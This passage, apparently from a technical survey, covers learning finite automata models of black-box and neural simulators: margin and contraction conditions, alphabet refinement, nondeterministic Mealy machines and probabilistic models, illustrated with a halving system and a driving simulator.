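- Contraction: if two runs receive the same input, the difference between their values shrinks at least by a fixed factor a < 1 at every step.
- Margin: no reachable value comes closer than m to a threshold.

Let D be the largest possible difference between two reachable values. After k shared inputs, two runs differ by at most aᵏD. If their labels differ, the two values lie on opposite sides of a threshold, and the margin puts them at least 2m apart. So if

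aᵏ D < 2m,

the labels must be equal, and each label depends only on the last k inputs. The smallest such k is the first whole number above ln(D/2m) / ln(1/a), or 1 if that quotient is negative. The automaton only has to store the previous k − 1 inputs, or all of them if the run is shorter. With two input symbols, this takes at most 1 + 2 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1 states.

If division by three replaces halving, so that x′ = x/3 + u, and θ = 1.1, then all values lie between −1.5 and 1.5, and D = 3. The reachable values nearest the threshold are 1, which occurs after a reset and one +1, and values just above 7/6, so the margin is 1/15. The condition becomes 3/3ᵏ < 2/15, which first holds for k = 3 and allows at most seven states. The true automaton has only two, because the output is *high* exactly when the last two inputs were both +1.

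Rabin proved a similar result for probabilistic automata in which every transition has a probability above some Δ > 0. If every input string's acceptance probability is at least δ away from the threshold, acceptance depends only on the last k inputs when (1 − 2Δ)ᵏ⁻¹ < 2δ.

#### A margin without contraction

Rabin's better-known theorem assumes only the margin δ. When a probabilistic automaton reads the same input after two different histories, the total difference between their state probabilities may not shrink, but it never grows. Two histories that need separate states must therefore be some minimum distance apart, and only finitely many points that far apart fit into a bounded space. If the probabilistic automaton has n states, one of them accepting, Rabin's bound on the size of the deterministic automaton is (1 + 1/δ)ⁿ⁻¹ states.

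Rabin's bound on the number of states can be far too high, as he showed with a system equivalent to division by three. If only sequences that end in five +1 inputs exceed the threshold, the bound allows 730 states, but an automaton that accepts or rejects sequences needs only six.

#### Finite automata without a margin

Neither result gives a necessary condition. In the halving system, reachable values come arbitrarily close to every threshold between −2 and 2, so none of these thresholds has a margin, but the automata for thresholds 0, 1 and 4/3 are still finite.

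With θ = 4/3, no fixed number of recent inputs is enough to determine the label. The input pair +1, −1 returns a run that started in A to A and one that started in B to B, however many times the pair is repeated. If +1, +1 follows, the last output is *low* for the run from A and *high* for the run from B, so the three-state machine can retain one bit of information indefinitely.

A tester also cannot verify a margin by sampling. One value near the threshold can disprove it, but even if every sampled value is far from the threshold, an unsampled one may be close. A full description of the system may not be enough to settle the question either. Kilian (1985) showed in *Two Undecidability Results in Probabilistic Automata Theory* that no algorithm can decide for every probabilistic automaton whether a given threshold has a margin.

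### Exact and approximate models in control theory

A margin requires a gap in the reachable values, and a result from control theory also relies on such a gap. In *Finite Uniform Bisimulations for Linear Systems with Finite Input Alphabets*, Fan and Tarraf (2015) looked for groupings of the values of x in which any given input moves all the values in a group to the same group. The groups then serve as the states of an exact finite automaton. They proved that such a grouping exists if the inputs include 0, the system is stable, and the reachable values, together with the values they approach, form at least two separate pieces.

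One of Fan and Tarraf's examples is a system with two state variables and five inputs. They first obtain five groups, which correspond to the most recent input, and then 25, which correspond to the last two inputs, so this is again an automaton with finite memory.

The borders between pieces follow the gaps, so the threshold in a safety requirement may fall inside a piece. The automaton then cannot determine that piece's label. For unstable systems, no well-behaved grouping exists in which the values around 0 form a bounded group. *Finite bisimulations for switched linear systems* (Gol, Ding and colleagues, 2014) gives exact finite models, within a bounded region, for another class of systems, which switch between several stable linear rules.

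#### Approximate models

A model that only has to be approximately right needs no gaps. Girard, Pola and Tabuada (2008), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems*, assume incremental stability, which means that all runs with the same inputs converge, wherever they started. They place a grid over the state space and, after each step, round to a nearby grid point. Rounding adds a new error every time, but contraction shrinks the old ones, so the total stays bounded. In one dimension, if each step multiplies differences by a and rounding adds at most η, the error never exceeds ε as long as

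η ≤ (1 − a) ε.

For the halving system, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 has η = 0.05 and keeps every value within 0.1 of the true one. It has 41 points between −2 and 2, so 41 states are enough for any threshold, including √2. However, labels can be wrong when the true value is within 0.1 of the threshold. To avoid missing a high value, an engineer can treat every grid value above θ − 0.1 as *high*.

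Slow contraction requires a grid with many points. Girard and colleagues applied their method to a model of a DC-DC converter, a circuit that raises a voltage by switching between two modes. Differences between trajectories shrink by only about 0.7% per step, so η has to be 145 times smaller than the desired precision. With two state variables, the grid then has roughly 10,000 points in each square whose side equals the precision.

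These constructions start from the system's equations, which someone testing a black box doesn't have. The method in *Mode Sequences as Symbolic States in Abstractions of Incrementally Stable Switched Systems* comes closer to what a learner can do, because it uses the last few inputs as the state and needs no grid. In the halving system, two runs that share their last six inputs differ by less than 4/2⁶, or about 0.06. Longer sequences can give any desired precision, but each added input doubles the number of sequences. For systems with random disturbances, *Symbolic Models for Stochastic Switched Systems* (2014) offers approximate models both with and without a grid.

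### Whether neural simulators contract

Hammer and Tiňo (2003), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, proved that recurrent networks do contract if they have small weights and activation functions that squash their input into a limited range. Such networks behave like machines that remember only a fixed number of recent inputs. Tiňo and Hammer, in *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, add that this holds even before training if the initial weights are small.

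Training can move the weights out of that range, and a useful simulator may need it to, because a network that contracts everywhere cannot remember indefinitely whether a door was left open. *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) states that recurrent networks in general can implement any finite-state machine, but contractive reservoir networks, whose recurrent weights stay fixed, cannot. A sliding window does not limit a video simulator's memory, because a simulator with a 77-frame window can preserve the open door for thousands of frames by copying it from each frame to the next.

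A tester can measure contraction by bringing the simulator into two different situations, applying the same inputs and random seed to both, and recording the distance between the outputs. If the distance shrinks steadily in many pairs, finite memory is plausible. If it levels off, the simulator retains information that the learner must represent as states.

### Finding the cause by repeating queries

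When the learner reports a conflict, the tester needs a log of both runs with their concrete inputs, random seeds and raw outputs. The tester can then separate the causes by repeating the runs with one thing changed at a time. These repeats have to bypass the learner's cache.

| Concrete inputs | Random seed | Cause if the outputs differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Imperfect reset, or randomness that the seed does not control |
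| Same | Different | Random simulator |
| Different, with the same names | Same | Several concretizations of one symbol |

The exact replay in the top row has to come first, because the other comparisons mean little if the same run cannot be reproduced. The tester should compare raw outputs instead of labels. In the imperfect-reset example, two runs might give 1.03 and 1.05, which are both labelled *high* although the fault is already visible in the raw values.

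If exact replays differ, the tester can restart the simulator's whole process before each run. If the differences disappear, the ordinary reset was not clearing all of the simulator's state. Outputs that depend on which run came before are another sign of this. Differences that remain after a restart point to uncontrolled randomness. For instance, parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time and round them differently.

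Once exact replays agree, the tester can run the same concrete inputs under many seeds, using about 300 to catch a change that occurs under only 1% of them. The tester then fixes the seed and swaps the concrete inputs of the two conflicting runs. If both tests are positive, the seed and the inputs both contribute to the conflict. If only the inputs matter, splitting the symbol can remove the conflict, whereas a random simulator needs a fixed seed or a different class of model.

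With fixed values, a fixed seed and exact resets, no conflicts can remain. If a table of labels still shows several successors, a label is ambiguous, and using the learner's states instead of the labels fixes this. If the hypothesis keeps growing, the tester can plot the number of states against the length of the tests. No plot can distinguish a very large automaton from an infinite one, but it helps to look at the raw values behind the newest states. If the runs that distinguish those states end very close to a threshold, the threshold may be creating the extra states.

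In that case a slightly stricter threshold is worth trying. Suppose *high* is the dangerous label in the halving system and the requirement limits x to 1.333. Lowering the threshold to 1.25 reduces the automaton from 105 states to four. If the smaller automaton never outputs *high* on the sequences that matter, x never exceeds 1.333 on them either.

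## Refining the input alphabet when a conflict appears

If two concrete inputs share a symbol but behave differently, splitting the symbol can remove the conflict. Engineers used to do this by hand, changing the mapper, restarting the learner and waiting for the next conflict. *Automata Learning with Automated Alphabet Abstraction Refinement* (Howar, Steffen and Merten, 2011) automated the procedure, so the learner splits symbols as it runs and keeps what it has already learned.

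### From a counterexample to a new symbol

The algorithm assumes a deterministic system, fixed output labels and a mapper without memory. It works as follows:

1. Choose one concrete input as the representative of each symbol. All output queries use only representatives, so they cannot conflict. The learner builds a hypothesis from them.
2. Test the hypothesis with arbitrary concrete inputs. A counterexample is a sequence c₁ … cₘ whose last output differs from the prediction.
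3. Replace every input in the counterexample by its representative and run the new sequence. If the last output is the same as before, the hypothesis lacks a state, and the learner adds one in the usual way. If it is different, the two runs conflict.
4. After a conflict, go back to the original counterexample and replace its inputs one at a time from left to right, running the sequence after each replacement. At some position the last output changes.
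5. Record a witness (p, c | r, d). Here c is the input at that position, r is its representative, p contains the representatives before it, and d contains the original inputs after it. The sequences p·c·d and p·r·d end in different outputs.
6. Split the symbol. Every concrete input that gives the same last output as c when placed between p and d moves to a new symbol, with c as its representative. The rest keep the old symbol.
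7. Resume learning with the larger alphabet.

The conflict over *brake* in the driving example shows how this works. The distances in that example fit a simulator in which the car starts 3 m/s faster than the car in front. Suppose −2.5 m/s² represents *brake* and a test finds the counterexample −0.5, −0.5, which ends in *shrinking*. Two brakes at −2.5 end in *growing*, so the two sequences conflict. Replacing only the first input gives −2.5, −0.5, and the gap goes from 28.25 to 28.00 metres, which is still *shrinking*. Replacing the second input as well changes the label to *growing*, so the witness has the prefix −2.5, the inputs −0.5 and −2.5, and an empty suffix.

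The mapper can find the new symbol for any other braking value with one query, by running −2.5 followed by that value. After the first brake the car is only 0.5 m/s faster than the one in front, so the gap keeps shrinking for values above −1 and stops shrinking for all others. The algorithm defines the new symbol only by the outcome of this test and never computes the threshold of −1.

### The message protocol

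Howar and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a software component that receives numbered messages. The input *msg* delivers a message. The component accepts it and outputs *ind* if its buffer is empty and the message number has the same parity as an internal counter. The counter starts at 0 and goes up by one with each accepted message. The input *recv* passes the stored message on, empties the buffer and returns an acknowledgement. Because the counter can grow without limit, the component has infinitely many states.

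The learner starts with two symbols, *msg* and *recv*, and message number 0 represents *msg*. The first hypothesis has three states, and the third is a dead end. Once the component has accepted and passed on one message, it expects an odd number, so it ignores every further message numbered 0. Then a test with the numbers 72 and 73 finds a counterexample:

| Sequence | Last output |
|---|---|
| msg(72), recv, msg(73) | *ind* |
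| msg(0), recv, msg(73) | *ind* |
| msg(0), recv, msg(0) | none |

Replacing 72 by 0 makes no difference, and *recv* is its own representative. Replacing 73 by 0 changes the output, so the witness consists of the prefix msg(0), recv; the inputs msg(73) and msg(0); and an empty suffix. All odd-numbered messages produce *ind* in this position and all even-numbered ones produce nothing, so *msg* splits into an even and an odd version.

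With three symbols, the learner finds a correct four-state automaton, in which the component accepts even and odd messages in turn, without prior information about parity. An engineer must still work out that the new symbol means "odd", because the algorithm provides only the witness and one example, number 73.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem assumes a deterministic system and a perfect equivalence oracle, which finds a counterexample whenever one exists. If the algorithm stops under these conditions, the learned automaton predicts the system's output for every input sequence, and the final alphabet is the coarsest determinism-preserving refinement of the initial one. This means that no conflict can occur with the final alphabet, and that any other refinement with this property makes at least the same distinctions.

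The alphabet is the coarsest possible because the algorithm never makes an unnecessary split. If a witness separates two inputs, placing each between p and d gives different outputs, so any alphabet that gave them the same symbol would cause a conflict. The algorithm does not merge symbols, though, so if an engineer starts with two that behave identically, both remain.

Each counterexample adds a state or a symbol, so an automaton with n states and k symbols takes at most n + k rounds. With counterexamples of length at most m, the total number of output queries is at most

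k · n² + m · (n + k).

For the message protocol, with four states, three symbols and a counterexample of length three, the limits are seven rounds and 69 queries.

The alphabet may remain too coarse without a perfect oracle, and a black box has none. Howar and colleagues still got the same result when they applied a prototype to the biometric passport, although it started from a much coarser alphabet than the hand-made one.

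The algorithm can stop only if some finite determinism-preserving alphabet exists, since otherwise the oracle would always find another conflict. A finite-state system always has such an alphabet. If it has n states and o outputs, each input sends every state to one of n states with one of o outputs, so there are at most (n · o)ⁿ different kinds of input. For an infinite-state system, it is enough that a finite automaton over some such alphabet describes it, as with the message protocol.

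### Continuous inputs can need infinitely many symbols

Many continuous systems do not meet this condition. One example is the earlier halving system, x′ = x/2 + u, starting from x = 0, but with u now any number from −1 to 1. The output is *high* if x′ is above 0 and *low* otherwise.

Let u and v be any two inputs with u < v. Suppose a prefix has brought the system to x = −(u + v). The next value is then

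- (u − v)/2 after input u, which is negative, so the output is *low*;
- (v − u)/2 after input v, which is positive, so the output is *high*.

Such a prefix always exists, because the system can reach every value strictly between −2 and 2. For 0.30 and 0.31, the single input −0.61 is enough, because the next value is then −0.005 for 0.30 and 0.005 for 0.31. Inputs near the ends of the range need longer prefixes. Separating 0.98 from 0.99, for example, takes a prefix of at least six inputs.

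Every pair of inputs therefore has a witness, and the coarsest determinism-preserving alphabet has a separate symbol for every number. With only the inputs +1 and −1 and the same threshold, this system needed one state and two symbols. On a computer the splitting would end eventually, but there are about two billion 32-bit numbers between −1 and 1. (Howar and colleagues assume a countable set of inputs, which includes all the numbers a computer can store but not all real numbers.)

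The driving example has the same problem. The first brake determines the closing speed, which determines how hard the second brake must be to stop the gap from shrinking. A first brake of −2.5 puts the threshold for the second brake at −1, and a first brake of −2 puts it at −2. By varying the first brake between −3 and 0, a tester can put this threshold anywhere in the braking range, so any two braking values eventually need different input symbols.

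Some simulators with real-valued inputs treat different values identically, so those values can share a symbol. If a simulator treats every acceleration above 3 m/s² as exactly 3, one symbol can cover all those values. If it rounds each action to one of eight codes before using it, eight symbols are enough. In most neural simulators, however, a slightly different action produces a slightly different next state, and the learner will eventually find a situation in which that difference changes a label.

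### What tolerances and caps give up

An engineer can force the refinement to stop, for example with a tolerance rule that inputs less than 0.01 apart never need different symbols. This rule does not define an alphabet by itself, because 0.300 is within 0.01 of 0.308, and 0.308 is within 0.01 of 0.316, but 0.300 and 0.316 are further apart. The grouping would then depend on which representatives the algorithm chose first, so there would no longer be a single coarsest alphabet.

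Fixed intervals avoid this. In the halving system, an engineer could divide the inputs into 200 intervals of width 0.01 and represent each by its midpoint. Every input is then within 0.005 of its representative. Because the system halves old differences at each step, a run with the original inputs and the same run with representatives always stay within 0.01 of each other. As with the grid models from control theory, a slightly lower threshold, here −0.01, then catches every high value. However, the automaton has about 200 states and 40,000 transitions, even though the system can be written in one line. A simulator that amplifies small differences has no such bound on the error.

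The other option is a cap on the number of symbols. A cap makes the amount of work predictable, but the alphabet depends on the order in which the counterexamples appear. In the halving system, each witness adds one cut, so a cap of 20 symbols allows 19 cuts. All of them could fall between 0.3 and 0.4, leaving the rest of the range undivided. The alphabet reaches the cap more slowly if the engineer accepts only splits that affect a hazard label such as *too close* and ignores those that affect only *shrinking* or *growing*.

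Both options leave some conflicts, so the theorem no longer applies. The hypothesis may be correct only for the representatives, as with an alphabet of fixed values. To cover the whole range, the engineer needs either an error bound like the one above or a model that allows several outputs for the same input.

### A separate alphabet for each state

The global algorithm splits a symbol in every state, even if the difference matters in only one. *Inferring Automata with State-Local Alphabet Abstractions* (Isberner, Howar and Steffen, 2013) instead gives each state its own alphabet. In one example, a system looks up telephone country codes. The user enters a continent and then a country, so the difference between Argentina and Brazil matters after "South America" but not after "Oceania".

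In the local version, each new state starts with a single symbol for all inputs. The state also has a decision tree that grows with each split. To assign a symbol to an input c, the mapper starts at the top of the tree, which stores a suffix d and an output. It runs a sequence that leads to the state, then c, then d, and compares the last output with the stored one. The result determines which branch to follow, and the leaf at the end holds the symbol and its representative.

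Counterexamples take more work because the right symbol for an input depends on the current state, and the hypothesis may predict the wrong state. The algorithm makes up to two checks at each position. It first replaces the input with its local representative. If this changes the last output, the algorithm splits a symbol in that state. Otherwise, it replaces everything up to that point with the standard sequence for the state that the hypothesis predicts next. If this changes the last output, the hypothesis has merged two states, and the algorithm separates them.

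Isberner and colleagues compared this local method with the global one and with a version of L* that uses every concrete input as a symbol. They ran all queries on simulated software and on automatically generated automata. Table cells with three numbers list the results for L*, the global method and the local method, in that order.

| System | States | Concrete inputs | Output queries | Equivalence queries |
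|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country codes | 204 | 200 | 320,200 / 10,953 / 2,600 | 1 / 201 / 204 |
| Generated, ten yes-or-no parameters | 75 | 1,024 | 80,473,959 / 2,795,183 / 80,455 | 26 / 1,060 / 111 |
| Biometric passport | 5 | 264 | 348,744 / 2,052 / 2,966 | 1 / 14 / 24 |
| Pots2 benchmark | 664 | 32 | 1,504,181 / 1,483,594 / 234,289 | 39 / 96 / 2,840 |

The local method needed far fewer output queries than L* in every case, though slightly more than the global method for the passport. It also produced more readable automata. In another benchmark, no state had more than four outgoing transitions, compared with 57 for L*. However, equivalence queries rose from 39 to 2,840 for Pots2. On a neural simulator, every equivalence query is a search through many test runs, so the extra equivalence queries could easily cancel out the savings in output queries.

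Local alphabets do not help with the halving system either. Right after a reset, the inputs 0.30 and 0.31 both give *high*. If the next input is −0.152, the output is *low* after 0.30 and *high* after 0.31. The initial state alone therefore needs infinitely many symbols.

*A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (Henry, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) uses "alphabet refinement" in a different sense. Its method starts from a finite alphabet and refines how a system's parallel components share the symbols, without splitting any symbol.

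### Intervals as labels

A witness determines which inputs belong to a symbol but does not describe them. If the inputs are numbers, an interval such as "from −1 up to 0" is easier to read and avoids the need to query every value. Mens and Maler (2015), in *Learning Regular Languages over Large Ordered Alphabets*, learn automata whose transitions are labeled with intervals, and they divide the number line separately for each state.

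Their algorithm represents each interval by its smallest value. It assumes that the teacher returns the shortest counterexample and, among those, the one with the smallest values, so the learner gets each boundary from a counterexample without searching for it. In one example, the inputs run from 0 up to but not including 100, and the system accepts or rejects each sequence. The hypothesis initially treats all first inputs alike, and the teacher returns the counterexample 50. The hypothesis must therefore be correct for every first input below 50, so the boundary is exactly 50. In a small example with five inputs, the algorithm took about 30 queries, compared with 80 for L*.

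A tester of a black box can find a counterexample but cannot know that it is the smallest. In *Active Learning of Symbolic Automata Over Rational Numbers*, Hagedorn, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that it is, and accept any counterexample. Their learner finds each boundary by a search similar to repeated halving, but on the Stern–Brocot tree, which contains every fraction once, with the simplest near the top. This search reaches a boundary at 1/3 by the path 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, whereas ordinary halving between 0 and 1 tries 1/2, 1/4, 3/8 and so on, and never lands exactly on it. The number of queries needed to learn a set of intervals grows in proportion to the number of bits needed to write down the boundaries.

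Hagedorn and colleagues get from intervals to whole automata by using an earlier theorem, which turns any efficient method for learning transition conditions into an efficient method for learning the automaton. MAT\*, which Argyros and D'Antoni published in 2018, has a similar structure. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* describes MAT\* as combining an automata learner with active learning of the conditions. For recorded data, *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) gives a more general passive method that includes intervals as one case.

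For a neural simulator, the exact fraction is rarely worth the effort. In the driving example, the witness shows that a second brake of −2.5 gives *growing* and one of −0.5 gives *shrinking*. Eight halvings locate the boundary at −1 to within 0.01, assuming the label changes only once between the two values. If the simulator also has a fault between −3.10 and −3.11, halving between −2.5 and −0.5 will not reveal it, and the interval below −1 will contain it.

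All these methods need a finite automaton with finitely many intervals per state. The halving system with continuous inputs has no such automaton, because its intervals would shrink to single points.

### Finer outputs and more memory

Splitting the output labels into finer ones never resolves a conflict. The two runs still have the same abstract inputs, and the outputs that already had different labels still have different ones.

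Finer output labels can create conflicts. In the driving example, *brake, brake* gives *shrinking, growing* for two hard brakes and *shrinking, shrinking* for two gentle ones. Suppose the engineer divides *shrinking* into "by more than 2 metres" and "by 2 metres or less". The first hard brake reduces the gap by 1.75 metres and the first gentle one by 2.75, so the runs now conflict after one step instead of two. This can make the cause easier to find, but it does not remove the conflict.

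A finer input alphabet can remove the conflict, because the two runs may then have different input symbols and a Mealy machine can give each run its own outputs. Giving the mapper more memory can do the same by letting an input's symbol depend on what happened earlier in the run. Neither change helps if the same concrete inputs, after identical observations, lead to different output labels, as they can in a random simulator.

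#### Tomte

In the login example, a mapper without memory would need infinitely many symbols for the same reason as in the halving system. If the user registered with password 7, logging in with 7 and logging in with 8 give different outputs. The same argument applies to any two passwords, so every pair has a witness. The hand-made mapper avoids this by storing the registered name and password.

Tomte, a tool by Aarts and colleagues, automatically determines what the mapper must store. It applies to systems that only test data values for equality and store only the first and last value of each parameter. The mapper records these values and compares each new input with those listed in a table, which is empty at first.

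During learning, the mapper uses a new value for every parameter unless a symbol requires a stored one, so values never match by accident. During testing, it draws random values from a small range, which makes matches common. If a test contradicts the hypothesis, Tomte replaces every value that matches an earlier one with a new one, except where the table already lists the match, and runs the test again. If the labels stay the same, the hypothesis itself is wrong. If they change, at least one match matters, so Tomte tries them one by one and keeps a match only if changing either of the two equal values changes the output. It adds that comparison to the table and restarts the learner.

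Refinement must end because there are only finitely many comparisons to add to the table, and Aarts and colleagues prove that no conflict can occur once it contains them all. For the login procedure, the full table would create more than 160 abstract inputs. Tomte stopped after two refinements, with seven abstract inputs, while the hand-made mapper had four. It also needed two refinements for the internet telephony protocol SIP and three for the passport. Aarts and colleagues checked that every learned model was equivalent to the original, but they tested only ordinary software and small puzzles.

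Equality tests are of little use for a neural simulator because it matters which of two accelerations is larger and how they add up, but hardly ever whether they are exactly equal. Aarts and colleagues expected that their approach could be extended to simple operations on data.

#### Memory for continuous systems

In principle, memory can also resolve the conflict in the halving system. A mapper that stores x could use two input symbols, one for inputs that bring x/2 + u above 0 and one for the rest. The first symbol always gives *high* and the second always gives *low*, so one state is enough. But the mapper then contains the rule x/2 + u, so there is nothing left to learn about the system.

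A partial version may still be useful. In the driving example, the mapper could estimate the closing speed from the last two distances and the last acceleration, then divide *brake* into "enough to stop the gap from shrinking" and "not enough". This removes the conflicts over *shrinking* and *growing* as long as the simulator follows the same physics as the estimate. Any remaining conflicts show where the network departs from those physics. However, a label for distances below 10 metres would bring back other conflicts, because two braking inputs that are both "enough" can leave different gaps.

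## Learning models that tolerate nondeterminism

Alphabet refinement cannot remove conflicts caused by randomness in the simulator, and for most continuous systems it never ends. An engineer can instead accept the conflicts and learn a model that allows several outputs for the same input. The model can list the possible outputs or give each one a probability. Its states can come from a learner, as before, or consist of the last few labels.

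No one appears to have published any of these kinds of model for a neural simulator. The closest work is CASTLE, which learned probabilistic models of conventional simulators from runs of neural agents.

### Listing every possible output

In a nondeterministic Mealy machine, a state can have several transitions for the same input. Suppose the mapper in the driving example picks −2.5 or −0.5 m/s² at random each time the learner sends *brake*. The first *brake* always gives *shrinking*. The second gives *growing* if both picks were −2.5, which happens in a quarter of the runs, and *shrinking* otherwise. The machine has a transition for each of the two outputs.

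*Learning Nondeterministic Mealy Machines* (Khalili and Tacchella, 2014) presents a learner for such machines, with tests on artificial machines and on a server for TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol. *Active Learning of Nondeterministic Finite State Machines* (Pacharoen, Aoki and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar learner based on L*. This learner requires the machine to be observable, which means that the state, input and output together determine the next state. Every finite nondeterministic machine has an observable equivalent with the same label traces, but if the original has n states, the equivalent may need up to 2ⁿ − 1, one for each set of states the original could be in.

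The rows of the observation table are now sequences of inputs and outputs, because inputs alone no longer identify a state. To fill each cell, the learner repeats the same query k times and records the set of outputs it sees. Two rows match if all their sets match.

This works under what Pacharoen and colleagues call the complete testing assumption: there is some number k such that k repeats of an input sequence reveal all its possible outputs. If the learner uses a large enough k and receives correct answers to its equivalence queries, it ends with the right machine. For n states, |I| inputs, |O| outputs and counterexamples of length at most m, the number of output queries is at most on the order of

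k · n · |I|² · |O| + k · m · n² · |I| · |O|.

Unlike the bound for L#, this one grows with the number of output labels and with the square of the number of inputs.

If k is too small, the learner can add spurious states to the model. In the driving example, five repeats of *brake, brake* miss *growing* 24% of the time. If the learner misses it in one row but sees it in another that leads to the same state, the two sets differ and the learner adds an extra state. Pacharoen and colleagues proved that the algorithm still stops in this case, though it may not produce a correct machine. A counterexample that contradicts a recorded cell shows that k was too small, and the tester has to start again with a larger k.

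In their experiments on randomly generated machines with ten inputs and five outputs, five repeats were not enough, so they used 20. The learner then needed 22,000 output queries for machines with 10 states and 222,402 for machines with 100. A model checker with access to the target machine answered the equivalence queries, which would not be possible if the target were a black box.

Twenty repeats have a 95% chance of revealing an output only if it occurs in at least 14% of runs. If 10,000 cells each have an output that occurs in 1% of runs, the learner needs about 1,200 repeats per cell, or 12 million runs, for a 95% chance of missing none of them. Some cells need more runs, because a run counts only if its first outputs match the row. If the row begins with an output that occurs in 1% of runs, 99% of runs don't count for that cell.

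If the assumption holds, the model contains every label trace that the system can produce. If a model checker then finds no path to *too close*, that result holds for every random seed. In practice, rare outputs are the most likely to be missing, and the hazard may well be one of them. The model also doesn't record how likely each output is, so a collision in one run out of a million looks the same as one in every second run.

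Volpato and Tretmans (2015), in *Approximate Active Learning of Nondeterministic IOTSs*, learn two models, one that leaves out some of the system's behaviour and one that allows behaviour the system doesn't have. A tester can trust violations found in the first and proofs obtained on the second. Their method still relies on an oracle that can detect when all outputs have appeared.

### Merging outputs to keep the model small

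Even a nondeterministic model can grow without limit if the labels reflect something the system counts. Pferscher's *Automata Learning for Security Testing and Analysis in Networked Environments* (2023) gives the example of a server to which any number of clients can connect. The only abstract input is *connect*. The server answers *ack* if the client is new. If the client is already connected, the server disconnects it and answers *closed*.

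This machine is not observable, because after *closed* there may or may not be other clients left. The mapper therefore counts the clients and outputs *closed all* when the last one leaves. This makes the machine observable, but an ordinary learner builds a separate state for each number of clients, which means 11 states for up to ten clients.

Pferscher's algorithm takes an additional input from the user, a function that groups the output labels into classes. Here *closed* and *closed all* form one class and *ack* forms another. The learner keeps two observation tables, one with the original labels and one with the classes:

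| Situation | Outputs for *connect* | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| No client connected | *ack* | *ack* |
| One client connected | *ack*, *closed all* | *ack*, *closed* |
| Two clients connected | *ack*, *closed* | *ack*, *closed* |

The learner compares rows only in the second table, where the last two rows match, so it merges them into one state. The final model has two states for any number of clients.

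The transitions keep their original labels, so the learner needs a check that the other algorithms don't have. When two rows match after merging but not before, it looks for outputs that only one of them has, such as *closed* in the example. It adds the corresponding sequence to the table to find out where that transition leads.

The smaller model allows some runs that the server cannot produce. For example, it allows *ack, ack, closed all*, although two clients cannot leave at the same time. In a safety analysis, such errors cause false alarms.

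Pferscher tested the method on five servers for MQTT, a messaging protocol for networked devices, with several clients at a time. She reports that it produced concise models in a reasonable time, particularly compared with a setup close to earlier work. The tables still contain sets of outputs, so the learner has to repeat its queries.

For a driving simulator, an engineer could put the labels "shrinking by more than 2 metres" and "shrinking by 2 metres or less" in one class. If the model is still too large, the engineer can merge more labels and learn again. A hazard label such as *too close* should stay in its own class. If it shares one with *close*, the learner may merge two states when only one of them is a step away from a collision, and a model checker will then report collisions from both.

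### Merging recorded runs by their frequencies

A Markov decision process adds probabilities. In the version that automata learners use, each state has an output label, and each pair of a state and an input has a probability distribution over next states. The process is deterministic in the sense that it meets the observability condition: the possible next states for each pair all have different labels, so the output shows which one the system has entered.

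IOALERGIA, the passive learner that CASTLE uses, builds such a model from recorded runs:

1. It arranges the runs in a tree. Runs with the same inputs and outputs so far share a node, and each node stores how often each output followed each input.
2. It looks for nodes with the same label and similar frequencies. Suppose output o followed input i in f₁ of n₁ cases at one node and in f₂ of n₂ cases at another. The nodes count as different if

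   |f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| > (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂) · √(½ ln(2/α)),

   where the user chooses α. A smaller α makes the test less willing to call two nodes different.
3. It applies the same test to the nodes that follow them, all the way down the tree.
4. If no test finds a difference, it merges the nodes and adds up their counts. At the end, it turns the counts into probabilities.

With α = 0.05, the square root is about 1.36. If an output occurred in 80 of 100 cases at one node and 60 of 100 at another, the difference of 0.20 is below the limit of 0.27, so the test treats the nodes as equal. If the counts are 800 and 600 out of 1,000, the difference is still 0.20 but the limit falls to 0.09, so the nodes become separate states.

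Telling small risks apart takes far more data. Suppose that braking leads to a collision in 0.1% of cases from one node and in 1% from another. The test separates the two nodes only after about 91,000 observations of each. Until then, IOALERGIA merges them unless some other output distinguishes them, and the merged node has an average of their risks. That average is 0.55% if the recordings contain both nodes equally often, but only 0.19% if the riskier one accounts for a tenth of the visits.

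### Active learning of Markov decision processes

IOALERGIA depends on what the recordings contain. An active learner can instead run more tests where it has little data. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019), in *L*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)*, present two algorithms for this. The first assumes a teacher who knows the exact probabilities. Each cell of its observation table contains a distribution, as in their example of a faulty coffee machine:

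| History | Press button | Insert coin |
|---|---|---|
| *init* | *init* 100% | *beep* 100% |
| *init*, coin, *beep* | *coffee* 80%, *init* 20% | *beep* 100% |
| *init*, coin, *beep*, button, *coffee* | *init* 100% | *beep* 100% |

Two histories belong to the same state if their rows match and they end in the same output. The first and third rows contain the same distributions, but one history ends in *init* and the other in *coffee*, so the model has three states.

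Tappler and colleagues proved that this algorithm stops and returns the smallest process that has the right output distribution after every history. The proof requires that finitely many states are enough to produce these distributions. A noisy simulator with continuous values may not meet this condition, because every earlier input can slightly change the probability of the next label.

The second algorithm estimates the probabilities by running tests, and it can produce an approximate model at any time. Its model converges to the correct one as the number of tests grows, but this result doesn't show how large the error is after a given number of tests. In experiments, which didn't include neural simulators, it produced more accurate models than IOALERGIA from about the same amount of data.

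### When the current label does not determine a probability

If an engineer counts how often each label follows another instead of using these algorithms, the resulting percentages depend on how the system was used during the count, even if the simulator is deterministic.

In the halving system, x′ = x/2 + u, with inputs +1 and −1 and a threshold of 1, the label *low* covers all values from −2 to 1. If the next input is +1, the next output is *high* exactly when x is above 0, so the label *low* alone doesn't determine that output. After the first step, x is above 0 exactly when the last input was +1, so knowing the last input is enough to predict the output.

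Suppose a tester chooses the inputs at random, with a share q of +1. Over a long run, the label is *low* unless the last two inputs were both +1, so its share is 1 − q². In a share q(1 − q) of all steps, the label is *low* and x is above 0. The probability that *low* and the input +1 lead to *high* is therefore

q(1 − q) / (1 − q²) = q / (1 + q).

| Share of +1 in the test inputs | Values of x within *low* | Probability of *high* after +1 |
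|---|---|---|
| 50% | Spread evenly from −2 to 1 | 33% |
| 90% | More of them above 0 | 47% |

Neither figure is wrong. Each is the correct frequency for one way of testing, and neither carries over to other inputs.

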